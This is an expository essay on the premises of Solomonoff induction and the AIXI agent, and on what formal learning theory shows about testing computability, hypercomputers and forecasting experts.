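# Testing the basic assumptions of idealised theories of intelligent agents

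## The theories, their premises and what testing them would mean

Idealised theories of intelligent agents describe how a reasoner would learn and act if it had unlimited computing time and memory. The leading examples are a theory of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, and AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter based on it in 2000. Solomonoff's theory covers only how to predict what comes next from everything observed so far. AIXI uses such predictions to choose actions.

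Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff's method gives a formal answer to the problem of induction, which is how past observations can justify expectations about the future. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. These claims rest on theorems, which in turn rest on premises about the world, which hypotheses should get more weight at the outset, the agent's goals and its position relative to the world. Whether any evidence could confirm or refute those premises is a separate question from whether the proofs are correct.

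### Sequences and programs

Solomonoff's theory treats learning as the prediction of a sequence. Observations arrive one at a time, coded as bits, and after each of them the predictor states a probability for the next. This is less narrow than it looks, since classification, regression and the learning of concepts can all take this form, as Rathmanner and Hutter point out. Behind such a predictor stands a probability measure μ, a rule that gives every finite string x a probability μ(x). Its forecast for the next bit b is a ratio:

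μ(b | x) = μ(xb) / μ(x)

The example throughout is the string 01010101010101010101, which is "01" repeated ten times. Most people would bet that the next bit is 0. The theory has to justify that bet and determine how large it should be.

It does so using programs. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's model of calculation by fixed rules, reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of instructions. It is in effect an ordinary program with unlimited time and memory. A universal Turing machine U can run the program of any other Turing machine, and U(p) = x means that U prints x when given the program p. Something is computable if a Turing machine can produce it to any required precision.

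Some precisely defined questions cannot be answered by any program. Let H(p, y) = 1 if program p eventually stops when it receives the input y, and H(p, y) = 0 if it runs for ever. Computing H is called the halting problem, and no program can do it for every p and y. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of a program p, determines whether p stops when it receives its own text, and does the opposite: D runs for ever if p would stop, and stops if p would run for ever. When D receives its own text, it stops if and only if it runs for ever, which is a contradiction. Running a program and watching it does not solve the problem, because a program that is still running after a billion steps may stop at the next one.

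### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p, and U is the reference machine, which acts as the programming language in which the lengths are measured. A different choice of U changes the numbers. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of a string of a trillion 0s, which is very simple despite its length because a short loop prints it. The alternating string would be just as simple at a trillion bits. A long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. A counting argument in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that, of all strings of a given length, at most a fraction 2^(−c) have a complexity more than c bits below that length. So at most about one string in a thousand can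 be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings.

The length of any program that prints x and stops is an upper bound on K(x). *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a mechanical way to improve this bound. The procedure runs every program up to roughly the length of x for t steps, records the length of the shortest one that has printed x and stopped, then raises t and repeats. The recorded length never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). But nobody can tell in general when it has done so, because a shorter program may still be running and the halting problem means there is no general way to determine whether it will ever stop.

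No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. Then a second program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least one million. That second program consists of the routine for K, a search loop and the number one million, which takes about twenty bits to write. If the routine is a few thousand bits long, the whole program is far shorter than a million bits, but it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. If the routine is longer, replacing the million with a large enough number gives the same contradiction. Vitányi adds that no computable procedure can converge on the complexity from below either. In testing, a person can therefore prove that a string is simple by producing a short program that prints it, but there is no general method for proving that a string is complex. Ordinary compression software finds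 no usable pattern in the binary digits of π, for instance, though a short program prints them.

### Random outcomes with computable probabilities

The theories require the world to be computable, which is a much weaker condition than being predictable. Much of the argument about their premises depends on the difference between a computable sequence and a computable measure.

An infinite sequence is computable if a single program prints it bit by bit without end, as programs can for 010101… and for the digits of π. A measure is computable if a program can work out the probability μ(x) of any finite string x. The measure for a fair coin is computable because every string of t flips has probability 2^(−t). But an endless run of fair flips yields, with probability one, a sequence that no program prints. Every program is a finite text, so one can list all programs, and therefore all computable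 sequences. The flips match any given sequence on the list for t flips with probability 2^(−t), which shrinks to zero as t grows. Each sequence therefore has probability zero, and so does the whole list. Legg and Hutter defend their framework by pointing out that the typical outcome of coin flipping is uncomputable but the measure behind it is computable, so their framework allows coin flipping as an environment.

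An environment is computable if its probabilities for the next observation, given the history, are computable. Deterministic sources are a special case, in which the measure puts all its probability on one computable sequence. Outcomes may also be random, so a source of truly random numbers is not in itself a counterexample to the premise that the environment is computable. A counterexample would need uncomputable probabilities, as with a coin whose chance of heads is a number whose digits no program can produce.

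### The universal prior

Solomonoff's starting probabilities, the universal prior, put programs and probabilities together. The prior probability of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

with no program counted if it merely extends another on the list. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, describe the same quantity in a more physical way: feed the reference machine random bits in place of a program, and M(x) is the chance that its output starts with x. A particular program of 30 bits turns up with probability 2^(−30), and each further bit halves the chance.

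For the alternating string, many programs print "01" ten times and then continue differently. The simplest just repeat "01" forever. A program that breaks the pattern after exactly twenty bits needs extra code to specify where. If that code adds twelve bits, the program gets 1/4,096 of the weight of the simplest one, and the predicted probability that the next bit is 0 is close to 1. For a string this short, the actual figures depend on the reference machine. The shortest program usually contributes most of the sum, so *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives the approximation M(x) ≈ 2^(−K(x)).

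M also covers random sources. Some programs have the form "copy out the bits that follow", each with a different string of bits after the instruction. If the instruction takes c bits, these programs together contribute 2^(−c) times the fair-coin probability of x. Every other computable measure contributes in the same way, so M amounts to a mixture, a weighted average of measures in which each has a positive weight. The mixture also includes more than the computable measures. Some programs print a few bits and then nothing more, so M's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. The full class consists of "semicomputable" rules, whose probabilities a program can approach from below, with no guarantee of how close it has come. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that the larger class is used because a program can list it, whereas no program can list exactly the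 computable measures.

### Scoring forecasts

Comparing predictors requires a penalty for bad forecasts. Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. The loss is one bit for a forecast of 1/2, 0.15 bits for a forecast of 0.9 that comes true, and infinite for a forecast of zero for something that then happens. The losses over a sequence x add up to −log₂ μ(x), so the total depends only on μ(x), the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

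Regret is how much more one predictor has lost in total than another on the same data. On the twenty alternating bits, a predictor that treats them as fair coin flips loses 20 bits. One that gives probability 0.9 each time to the bit that continues the alternation, including the opening 0, loses about 3 bits, so the coin predictor's regret is about 17 bits.

The Bayes factor carries the same information as the regret, which is its base-2 logarithm. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Here it is 1.8 to the twentieth power, or about 127,000 to one in favour of the alternating source. A person who began by thinking that source a thousand times less likely than a fair coin should end up thinking it about 127 times more likely than a fair coin.

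Dominance is the property on which most of the theorems about Solomonoff's method depend. A prior ξ dominates a measure μ if there is some fixed constant c > 0 such that ξ(x) ≥ c · μ(x) for every string x. However long the data, the prior never gives them less than that fixed fraction of what μ gives them. Any mixture dominates each of its members, and the proof takes one line. If ξ gives the measures μ₁, μ₂, … the positive weights w₁, w₂, …, then

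ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + … ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x)

because none of the terms left out is negative. In logarithms this becomes a bound on regret, which Sterkenburg derives: the mixture never loses more than −log₂ wᵢ bits to its member μᵢ. If a rival has weight 2^(−100), the mixture falls at most 100 bits behind it, whether the sequence has a thousand bits or a trillion.

### AIXI and its four premises

AIXI applies this machinery to an agent that acts. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, made up of an observation and a numerical reward r. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins, worth a dollar in total, if the guess is right. Always guessing "one" is the best policy with fair coins, but another guess may do better if the coins are heavily biased, and a good player will learn this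 from experience.

With m as the last step that counts, AIXI's choice at step t is

aₜ = argmax_aₜ Σ_eₜ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

where

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over the programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ

The second line is the universal prior adapted to a world that responds to the agent's actions. It gives the total weight of all programs that would return the percepts e if they received the actions a, which excludes programs that conflict with the history so far. The first line adds up the rewards on each possible future, weights the total by that future's probability, and assumes that the agent will also choose the best action at every later step. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) presents the result as a union of sequential decision theory with Solomonoff's induction and names its uncomputability as the major drawback.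 As defined, AIXI is even harder to compute than K. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can converge on AIXI's choices even with unlimited time, partly because a program cannot always determine whether two actions are exactly tied. A program can, however, converge on the choices of a variant that accepts a nearly best action.

Four premises go into these two lines:

1. The environment is computable.
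2. Simpler hypotheses deserve more weight.
3. The agent maximises its expected total reward.
4. The agent is separate from its environment.

AIXI assumes computability because the second sum runs over programs. A world contributes a term only if some program can produce its probabilities, or at least approach them from below. AIXI gives any other world no weight, before or after any observation. Leike and Hutter say that agents of this type typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses, but they regard this premise as rather weak because the class of hypotheses is so large. Genewein and colleagues extend AIXI's optimality to every physically realisable environment by assuming that a Turing machine can simulate all physical processes. They describe this assumption, a form of the physical Church–Turing thesis, as widely accepted but not undisputed.

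The factor 2^(−ℓ(q)) expresses a preference for simplicity by giving shorter programs more weight. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can spread probability evenly over infinitely many programs, but data alone cannot determine which programs to favour. For example, almost everyone expects 10 after the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, but Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Both rules fit the data equally well, so the only reason to choose 10 is a preference for the simpler rule.

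The reward premise is expressed in the bracket (rₜ + … + rₘ) and the operations around it, which average over percepts and maximise over actions. It combines two assumptions, that the agent aims to maximise a sum of rewards and that it ranks uncertain prospects by their average value. The first can be changed on its own. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum with a much more general utility function on whole histories, subject to a continuity condition, and keeps the rest of the construction.

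Separation is harder to spot because it is built into the notation. In U(q, a₁…aₘ), actions go in, percepts come out, and nothing else passes between agent and world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes this as a Turing machine with a one-way input tape for actions and a one-way output tape for observations and rewards. No program q can alter the procedure that picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason and repeat the usual comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. AIXI is also incomputable, so it cannot be among the computable programs it considers.

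Solomonoff's predictor needs only the computability and simplicity premises. Authors differ on which assumptions to list for AIXI. Genewein and colleagues list the computable environment, the universal prior and the choice of a time horizon or discounting scheme as core assumptions. They discuss the agent's place outside its environment class later, as a shortcoming.

### Claims, norms and conveniences

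One has to know what kind of statement a premise is before asking for evidence. Researchers use these premises as claims about the world, as norms for reasoning and as modelling conveniences, and sometimes a single passage does two of these. For example, Legg and Hutter restrict their environments to computable ones for convenience, arguing that no computer could otherwise test an agent in them. They also make a claim about the world when they say there is no evidence that a Turing machine cannot simulate the physical universe.

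Only a claim about the world can be tested in the ordinary sense. Testing it means working out what observations to expect if it is true and if it is false, making the observations, and updating one's confidence by the Bayes factor.

A norm is a standard for how one ought to reason, and a bad outcome does not refute it. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player wins the note by saying "Yes" and loses it by saying "No". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes" without hesitation, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that note. A player who has not noticed the pattern may say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still regard "Yes" as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew, and this seems right. People criticise a norm by showing that it contradicts itself,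 that nobody could follow it, or that it gives no guidance. Sterkenburg makes the last kind of criticism of the advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor, which he finds too weak to help anyone design a learning method. Measurement is relevant only where the defence of a norm depends on a fact. For example, if the reason for preferring simple hypotheses is that the world is simple, then evidence about the world bears on the preference.

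Showing that an assumption made for convenience is false may tell us nothing new. Nobody thinks that a real agent stands outside the universe, and Wyeth and Hutter say that a general artificial intelligence would presumably need to know that its computations obey the laws of physics. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the clean separation between agent and environment as the typical assumption in work on single agents that learn from reward. The useful questions about such an assumption are how much goes wrong because of it and whether the theorems still hold in a model that drops it.

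Evidence against a premise in one use may therefore not count against it in another. If experiments show that people do not maximise expected reward, the premise is wrong as a description of human choice, but the advice to maximise expected reward is unaffected. Similarly, Sterkenburg separates the assumption that nature generates its sequences computably, which he calls hard to evaluate, from the more modest point that forecasters can only use computable methods, whatever nature does. The regret bound above holds on every sequence, so someone who accepts the modest point can use it without taking a view on whether nature is computable.

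The claim about nature, that the environment is computable, is the obvious one to test, but it is awkward to test with a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor needs two hypotheses that each give the data a definite probability, as "the coin is fair" does. The computability claim gives no definite probability because it doesn't specify which computable measure is the right one.

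## What observations could settle about computability: results from formal learning theory

A claim that gives the data no definite probability may still be testable in another way. We can ask whether some procedure that reads more and more data is guaranteed to arrive at the truth about the claim. Formal learning theory studies this question. It grew out of work by the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold in the 1960s, and Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, later developed it into a general account of what scientific methods can achieve.

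### Certainty and the limit

Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, consider a scientist who receives an infinite sequence of observations, the data stream, one at a time. They treat a hypothesis as the set of streams on which it is true. A test method is a rule that takes the data so far and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. The method must succeed on every possible stream. Otherwise the standard would be trivial, because for any single stream there is a method that ignores the data and returns the right answer.

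The strictest standards demand certainty. A method verifies a hypothesis with certainty if it eventually announces "true" when the hypothesis is true, and never does so when it is false. It refutes a hypothesis with certainty if it eventually announces "false" when the hypothesis is false, and never does so when it is true. A method that does both decides the hypothesis with certainty. For a stream of bits, "a 1 will appear" is verifiable with certainty, since a method can wait for a 1 before announcing "true". "No 1 will ever appear" is refutable with certainty, since a method can announce "false" once a 1 appears. It is not verifiable with certainty, because however many 0s a method has seen when it announces "true", the next bit could still be a 1. Kelly and Schulte trace this argument to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus.

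The weaker standards do not require certainty. A method verifies a hypothesis in the limit if it returns "true" from some point on exactly when the hypothesis is true. Before that point it may change its verdict any number of times. When the hypothesis is false, the method only has to avoid settling on "true", so it may keep changing its verdict for ever. Refutation in the limit is defined the same way, with "true" and "false" swapped. A method decides a hypothesis in the limit if it always settles on the right verdict.

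The hypothesis that only finitely many 1s will appear is compatible with every finite stretch of data, and so is its denial. A method that returns "true" after each 0 and "false" after each 1 nevertheless verifies the hypothesis in the limit. No method refutes it in the limit, because an opponent who chooses the bits can make any method fail. The opponent supplies a 0 whenever the method's latest verdict is "false" and a 1 otherwise. If the method settles on "false", the stream contains only 0s from some point on, so the hypothesis is true and the method is wrong. If it does not, the stream contains infinitely many 1s, so the hypothesis is false and the method has failed to refute it.

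Someone who uses a limiting method never learns that it has settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. The entry also shows that waiting for a contradiction can fail. Suppose either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. An inquirer who assumes the first until the data contradict it will keep it for ever, even if it is false, because every black swan seen could be one of the exceptions. An inquirer who switches whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour will settle on the truth.

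Gold and Putnam showed in 1965 that these standards correspond exactly to the lowest levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies statements by their logical form. One writes the hypothesis as a condition that a program can check, preceded by alternating blocks of "there is" and "for every". The subscript in a level's name is the number of blocks, and the letter is Σ if the first block is "there is", Π if it is "for every", and Δ if the hypothesis can be written both ways.

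| What a computable method can do | Level | Form of the hypothesis | Example for a stream of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide with certainty | Δ₁ | both of the next two | The third bit is 1 |
| Verify with certainty | Σ₁ | there is an n such that … | A 1 appears |
| Refute with certainty | Π₁ | for every n, … | No 1 ever appears |
| Decide in the limit | Δ₂ | both of the next two | Exactly one 1 appears |
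| Verify in the limit | Σ₂ | there is an n such that for every m, … | Only finitely many 1s appear |
| Refute in the limit | Π₂ | for every n there is an m such that … | Infinitely many 1s appear |

A parallel classification applies to ideal testers, who have no computing limits. *The Randomness of Empirical Data, the Simplicity of Hypotheses, and Extreme Priors* (Schatz, 2015) describes it topologically. An ideal tester can verify a hypothesis with certainty if the set of data streams on which it is true is open, meaning that whenever the hypothesis is true, some finite stretch of data guarantees it. Refutation with certainty corresponds to closed sets, the complements of open ones, and verification in the limit corresponds to countable unions of closed sets. Comparing the two classifications shows whether a test fails because the data contain too little information or because the tester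 cannot compute enough.

### Whether a data stream is computable

The deterministic form of the computability premise is the hypothesis that some program prints the whole data stream. No finite amount of data can verify or refute it. Any finite string has a computable continuation, since a program can print the string and then 0s for ever. It also has uncomputable continuations, such as an infinite sequence of bits that record, for each program in turn, whether it halts.

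An ideal tester can verify in the limit the hypothesis that the data stream is computable. Suppose the tester has a list of all the computable streams. After each observation, the tester finds the first stream on the list that agrees with all the data so far, and returns "true" if this is the same stream as last time and "false" if it has changed. If the data stream is computable, it is on the list. The data eventually rule out every different stream listed before it, and from then on the tester always returns "true". If the data stream is uncomputable, every stream on the list eventually disagrees with the data, so the tester returns "false" infinitely often.

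Even an ideal tester cannot refute the hypothesis in the limit. The proof again uses an opponent who chooses the bits, this time with the list of computable streams at hand:

1. The opponent supplies 0s until the method returns something other than "false". If that never happens, the method has settled on "false" for a stream that ends in 0s. Such a stream is computable, so the method has failed.
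2. Otherwise the opponent adds one bit, chosen to differ from the bit that the first stream on the list has in that position.
3. The opponent returns to step 1 and uses the second stream on the list, then the third, and so on.

If this goes on forever, the resulting stream differs from every stream on the list, so it is uncomputable. But the method never settles on "false", because it returns something else infinitely often.

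A tester who is limited to computable methods cannot even verify the hypothesis in the limit. Suppose some computable method did so:

1. Take any finite string. It has uncomputable continuations, and on each of these the method must return something other than "true" infinitely often. So some longer string that begins with the given one gets such a verdict.
2. A program can find a longer string of this kind by running the method on all continuations in order of length. Step 1 guarantees that the search ends.
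3. The program prints the new bits, takes the longer string as its starting point and searches again.

This program prints an infinite stream, so the stream is computable. But at infinitely many points in the stream, the method does not output "true", so it does not verify the hypothesis in the limit.

The ideal tester succeeded only because it had a list of all computable streams, which no program can produce. If a program could produce the list, another program could print the opposite of the first bit of the first stream, the opposite of the second bit of the second stream, and so on. The resulting stream would be computable but missing from the list. A computable tester can list programs instead, but some of them eventually stop printing, and the tester cannot tell whether a program that has stopped printing will ever resume. The hypothesis that a stream is computable means that there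 is a program such that, for every position, there is a running time after which the program has printed the correct bit. This statement has three blocks of quantifiers, one more than limiting methods can handle. A tester with a device that solves the halting problem could remove the last block and would succeed in the limit.

So the tester has two problems of the same kind. The next observation may break a pattern, and a computation that has long produced no output may produce some at its next step. The essay *Uncomputability* treats uncomputable formal problems as an internal version of the problem of induction, and recommends that in both cases we accept procedures that converge without indicating that they have done so. *Why you'll never know whether Roger Penrose is a computer* (Glymour and Kelly, 1990) raised the question of computability about Penrose himself, a physicist who had argued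 that human thought is not computable.

Success on every possible stream may be too much to ask. Kelly and Schulte note that, for any hypothesis of the kinds discussed here, a reasoner who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule has a weaker guarantee. The reasoner's own prior gives probability one to the streams on which the updates converge to the truth. For example, someone who starts by giving half the probability to computable streams and half to fair coin flips would expect to find out which it is. But this prior gives probability zero to almost every way in which a stream could be uncomputable without looking like coin flips. The guarantee therefore depends on the prior, which the evidence would itself have to support.

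### Programs of limited length and running time

Computability becomes testable once we limit the program's length and running time. Suppose the hypothesis is that some program of at most n bits prints the data stream and needs at most t steps for each bit. A tester can run all these programs and discard each one that prints a wrong bit or exceeds its time. If the hypothesis is true, at least one program is never discarded. If it is false, each of the finitely many programs eventually fails, and the tester can announce "false" once it has discarded them all. The hypothesis is therefore refutable with certainty by a computable method.

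For n = 20 there are 2,097,151 programs, including the shorter ones. Suppose the data are 60 flips of a fair coin. There are 2⁶⁰ possible results, and the programs can match at most 2,097,151 of them, so the chance that any program matches the data is less than 2⁻³⁹, or about one in 550 billion. Sixty bits are almost certain to refute the hypothesis. With t set at a million steps, the test takes at most 1.3 × 10¹⁴ steps, or about a day and a half on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

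The data needed grows slowly with program length, but the computing needed grows much faster. For programs of up to 100 bits, 140 coin flips give the same odds, but a tester would have to run about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs. In practice, the method works only for very short programs or for special families that are easier to search.

The tester can also raise the limits after each refutation, returning "false" when a limit fails and "true" otherwise. This verifies in the limit that some program prints the stream with some fixed maximum number of steps per bit. The hypothesis excludes streams whose bits take longer and longer to compute, but many of these can be included if the step limit grows with the bit's position according to a fixed formula. The lack of any limit on running time is therefore what defeats the computable tester. Refutation in the limit remains impossible, because the opponent's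 argument also works for these narrower hypotheses.

No series of such refutations can refute computability in general, because a program slightly longer than the data can always print that data. A refutation also does not show that the source has uncomputable probabilities, since the fair coin in the example has computable ones.

Physics has a similar relation between a framework and the specific hypotheses within it. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) proves that any finite set of positions, velocities and accelerations that a smooth motion could produce is compatible with some Newtonian force law, so the general framework excludes no such data. But the hypothesis that no force acts on a particle is easy to refute, because two positions determine the line on which all later positions must lie.

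The same paper discusses the economist Itzhak Gilboa's defence of an unfalsifiable axiom in the theory of choice. Gilboa accepts the axiom so that he can use a convenient mathematical model, since the axiom has no empirical content of its own. One could defend computability in the same way, because adding it to a theory of deterministic streams excludes no finite data. This is a reasonable defence of computability as a modelling convenience, but it gives no reason to believe that nature is computable.

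### A box that reports halting times

Could observations also support the opposite view, that something in the world is uncomputable? A hypothetical box accepts the text of any program and returns either the number of steps after which the program stops or the word "never". If every answer is right, no program could produce all of them, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

A computer can nevertheless expose any false answer. If the box returns 5,000, the tester runs the program for 5,000 steps and checks that it stops exactly then. If the box returns "never", the tester runs the program indefinitely, and the answer is false if the program ever stops. A tester who asks about every program in turn and divides the computing time among all the unfinished checks will find any error after a finite time. The hypothesis that the box is always right is therefore refutable with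 certainty. A method that returns "true" until it finds an error also decides the hypothesis in the limit.

The test can be extremely slow. No computable formula gives a waiting time after which the answer "never" is safe to accept, because such a formula would solve the halting problem. However many answers have passed the test, an ordinary computer with a large enough table of stored results could have produced them.

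The numbers in the answers are essential. Suppose a simpler box returns only "stops" or "never". If it returns "stops" for a program that runs for ever, the tester cannot prove the answer false, however long they wait. Kelly and Schulte show that no computable method can verify, even in the limit, that this box is always right.

Their general result is about hypotheses that fix every observation in advance. If only finitely many observations are possible at each stage, and a computable method can refute such a hypothesis with certainty or verify it in the limit, then a program can compute all its predictions. In the simplest case, the method refutes with certainty and the observations are bits. To find the hundredth bit, a program applies the method to all possible strings of increasing length and drops each string for which the method returns "false". Because each stage has only two possible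 outcomes, at some length every string with the wrong hundredth bit has been dropped, and the remaining strings all have the right one. When the observations are numbers, each stage has infinitely many possible outcomes, and this search may never end.

### Kelly and Schulte's theorem and Kosoy's claim

A computer can test some theories whose predictions it cannot compute, contrary to a common picture of science in which one derives each prediction from a theory and compares it with the data before deriving the next. The halting-time box is one example, and Kelly and Schulte's main theorem goes much further. They construct a hypothesis that determines every observation and that a computer can refute with certainty, although its predictions lie beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. This means that no finite number of blocks of "there is" and "for every" is enough to define them.

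The construction begins with a stream that lists the truth values of statements from every level of the hierarchy. Nobody can compute this stream, but the levels constrain one another, because the truth of a "there is" statement depends on its instances one level down. Together, these constraints have the form "for every … there is …" and only one stream satisfies them all, so the hypothesis that the data are this stream is refutable in the limit. Kelly and Schulte then attach to each entry the smallest number that shows the "there is" part to be true. A tester can now check that number instead of searching for one, which leaves only "for every" and makes the new hypothesis refutable with certainty. In the same way, the halting-time box reports a number of steps that a tester can check instead of searching for it.

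Some of the checks refer to entries that have not arrived yet, so the tester may discover only later that the data had already contradicted the hypothesis. Kelly and Schulte prove that some such delay is unavoidable. This is a problem for Bayesian reasoners, who must give a hypothesis probability zero as soon as the data contradict it. No reasoner whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic can recognise the contradiction at once. No such Bayesian converges to the right verdict about this hypothesis on every stream, although an ordinary computer program does. Kelly and Schulte built the hypothesis for this purpose, and they leave open whether any hypothesis of scientific interest behaves the same way.

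The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy is more sceptical about hypercomputers, devices that compute what no Turing machine can. She argues that because our brains are not hypercomputers, we could never fully test the theory that the world contains one. More precisely, she claims that for a device and a particular uncomputable function, no sequence of computable tests can produce a degree of confidence that approaches 1 if the device computes the function and 0 if it does not.

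Kelly and Schulte's results imply that she is right about functions with yes-or-no values. The claim as stated is false for functions whose values are numbers because, as the halting-time box shows, a tester's confidence can rise towards 1 as more checks succeed and drop to 0 at the first error.

Kosoy's argument contains a reply to this example. When asked about a program that never stops, a deceptive box might start writing a number whose digits never end, and however much of it the tester read, it would just look like a very large number. Kelly and Schulte exclude this case by treating each observation as a complete number. If the answers arrive digit by digit, the box's output is a stream with finitely many possibilities at each stage, and their own theorem supports Kosoy. The disagreement is about what counts as a single observation. Kosoy's version seems closer to practice, since instruments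 have finitely many possible readings at any moment. But a tester who is willing to assume that every answer ends can still use Kelly and Schulte's method.

Kosoy also accepts that one could slowly become confident that a device is some kind of hypercomputer without learning which kind. A box that gives yes-or-no answers is enough for this. Suppose the box must return the output of every program that prints a single bit and stops, but may give any answer for other programs. No computable box can always meet this condition, because someone could write a program that works out the box's answer about that very program and then prints the opposite bit. The hypothesis that the box meets the condition therefore implies that the box is uncomputable. If the hypothesis is false, a computer can refute it with certainty by running the programs until it finds an error.

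Kosoy concludes that a reasoner doesn't need uncomputable hypotheses even here, since the checking procedure is computable and expresses everything the reasoner could learn. One objection is that if the universe were uncomputable, computable physical theories would fail, and we could detect this by comparing their predictions with experiment. She replies that if the theories include chance, an uncomputable pattern could go undetected in the outcomes they treat as random. Whether physics allows such a device is a separate question.

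### Random sources

AIXI needs a premise about probabilities, and even the complete infinite data stream may not settle whether that premise is true. The computable fair-coin measure typically produces an infinite sequence of flips that no program prints, but an uncomputable measure gives that same sequence probability one. Both measures fit everything that anyone will ever observe. Schatz calls a hypothesis globally underdetermined if the entire stream of evidence is consistent with both its truth and its falsity, and the claim that the environment is computable is underdetermined in this sense. It isn't even a hypothesis in Kelly and Schulte's sense, because its truth depends on more than the data stream. *The Model Theory of Falsification* includes a similar argument that the claim "the world is, at a fundamental level, random" is unfalsifiable on several ways of making it precise.

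Further assumptions can narrow the possibilities. Suppose we know that the source is a coin with a fixed chance of heads and that the flips are independent. A finite sample is still logically compatible with every chance strictly between 0 and 1. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) starts from this difficulty and defines what it means to verify a statistical hypothesis. The natural replacement for certainty is a small probability of error. In this sense, if the chance of heads is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, a long run of flips can verify that it lies in that range.

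Flips cannot settle whether a coin's chance of heads is a computable number. About a million flips determine the chance to within roughly 0.0005, or about ten binary digits. Each further digit takes four times as many flips, so twenty digits take about a trillion. Every interval, however small, contains both computable numbers, such as fractions, and uncomputable ones. Whether a number is computable depends on its entire infinite sequence of digits, and any finite sample fixes only the first few.

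### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Economists have studied whether a good record of forecasts could show that someone has found the true probabilities, a problem known as testing experts. In each period an expert states probabilities for the next outcome, and a test specifies which finite records of forecasts and outcomes lead to rejection. A reasonable test should rarely reject an expert who knows the true probabilities. The question is whether such a test will reject someone who knows nothing about the source.

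*Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) describes a simple test for outcomes of 0 and 1. The expert gets a penalty point when the outcome is on the wrong side of the forecast, for example a 1 after a forecast below 1/2, and a credit point otherwise. The test rejects the expert if, after many periods, the penalties exceed the credits by more than a small fraction of the number of periods.

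An ignorant expert can pass with the following strategy. Let R₀ be the excess of wrong over right forecasts among those of at least 1/2, and R₁ the same excess among those below 1/2, with either set to zero if it would be negative. The expert forecasts 1/4 with probability R₀/(R₀ + R₁) and 3/4 otherwise, and simply forecasts 3/4 if R₀ is zero. Suppose both numbers are positive and the next outcome is a 1. With probability R₁/(R₀ + R₁) the forecast was 3/4 and R₀ falls by one. With probability R₀/(R₀ + R₁) it was 1/4 and R₁ rises by one. To first order, the expected change in R₀² + R₁² is proportional to

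−R₀ · R₁/(R₀ + R₁) + R₁ · R₀/(R₀ + R₁) = 0

and an outcome of 0 gives the same result with the signs reversed. The sum of squares therefore grows by at most about one per period on average, so the excess of penalties grows no faster than the square root of the number of periods. After 10,000 periods the expected excess is at most about 141 points, or 1.4% of the number of periods, and this share keeps shrinking. None of this depends on how the outcomes come about.

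A stricter test of the same type would not help. Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni, and separately Shmaya, proved in 2008 that an ignorant expert can pass any test that rejects only on finite records of actual forecasts and outcomes, if the test rarely rejects experts who know the truth. We can treat the test as a game between the expert and nature. If the expert knew how nature chooses its outcomes, even by a lottery among many processes, the expert could pass by forecasting the corresponding probabilities. The minimax theorem for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss then implies that a single randomised strategy passes with high probability, whatever nature does.

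Some tests can still catch ignorant experts if the experts must state in advance what they would forecast after every possible history, including those that never occur. Such tests also exist if the tester can assume that the source belongs to a suitably restricted class. In the second case, the record is informative only because of an assumption about the environment, so it cannot be independent evidence for that assumption.

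Hu and Shmaya add the requirement that a computer can carry out the test, since otherwise nobody could write it into a contract. They then construct such a test and show that, without knowledge of the source, every computable strategy fails it on some computable source. The argument is similar to Putnam's case against a universal predictor. An expert who knows the source still passes with high probability, even if the source is uncomputable, as long as the probabilities are rational numbers.

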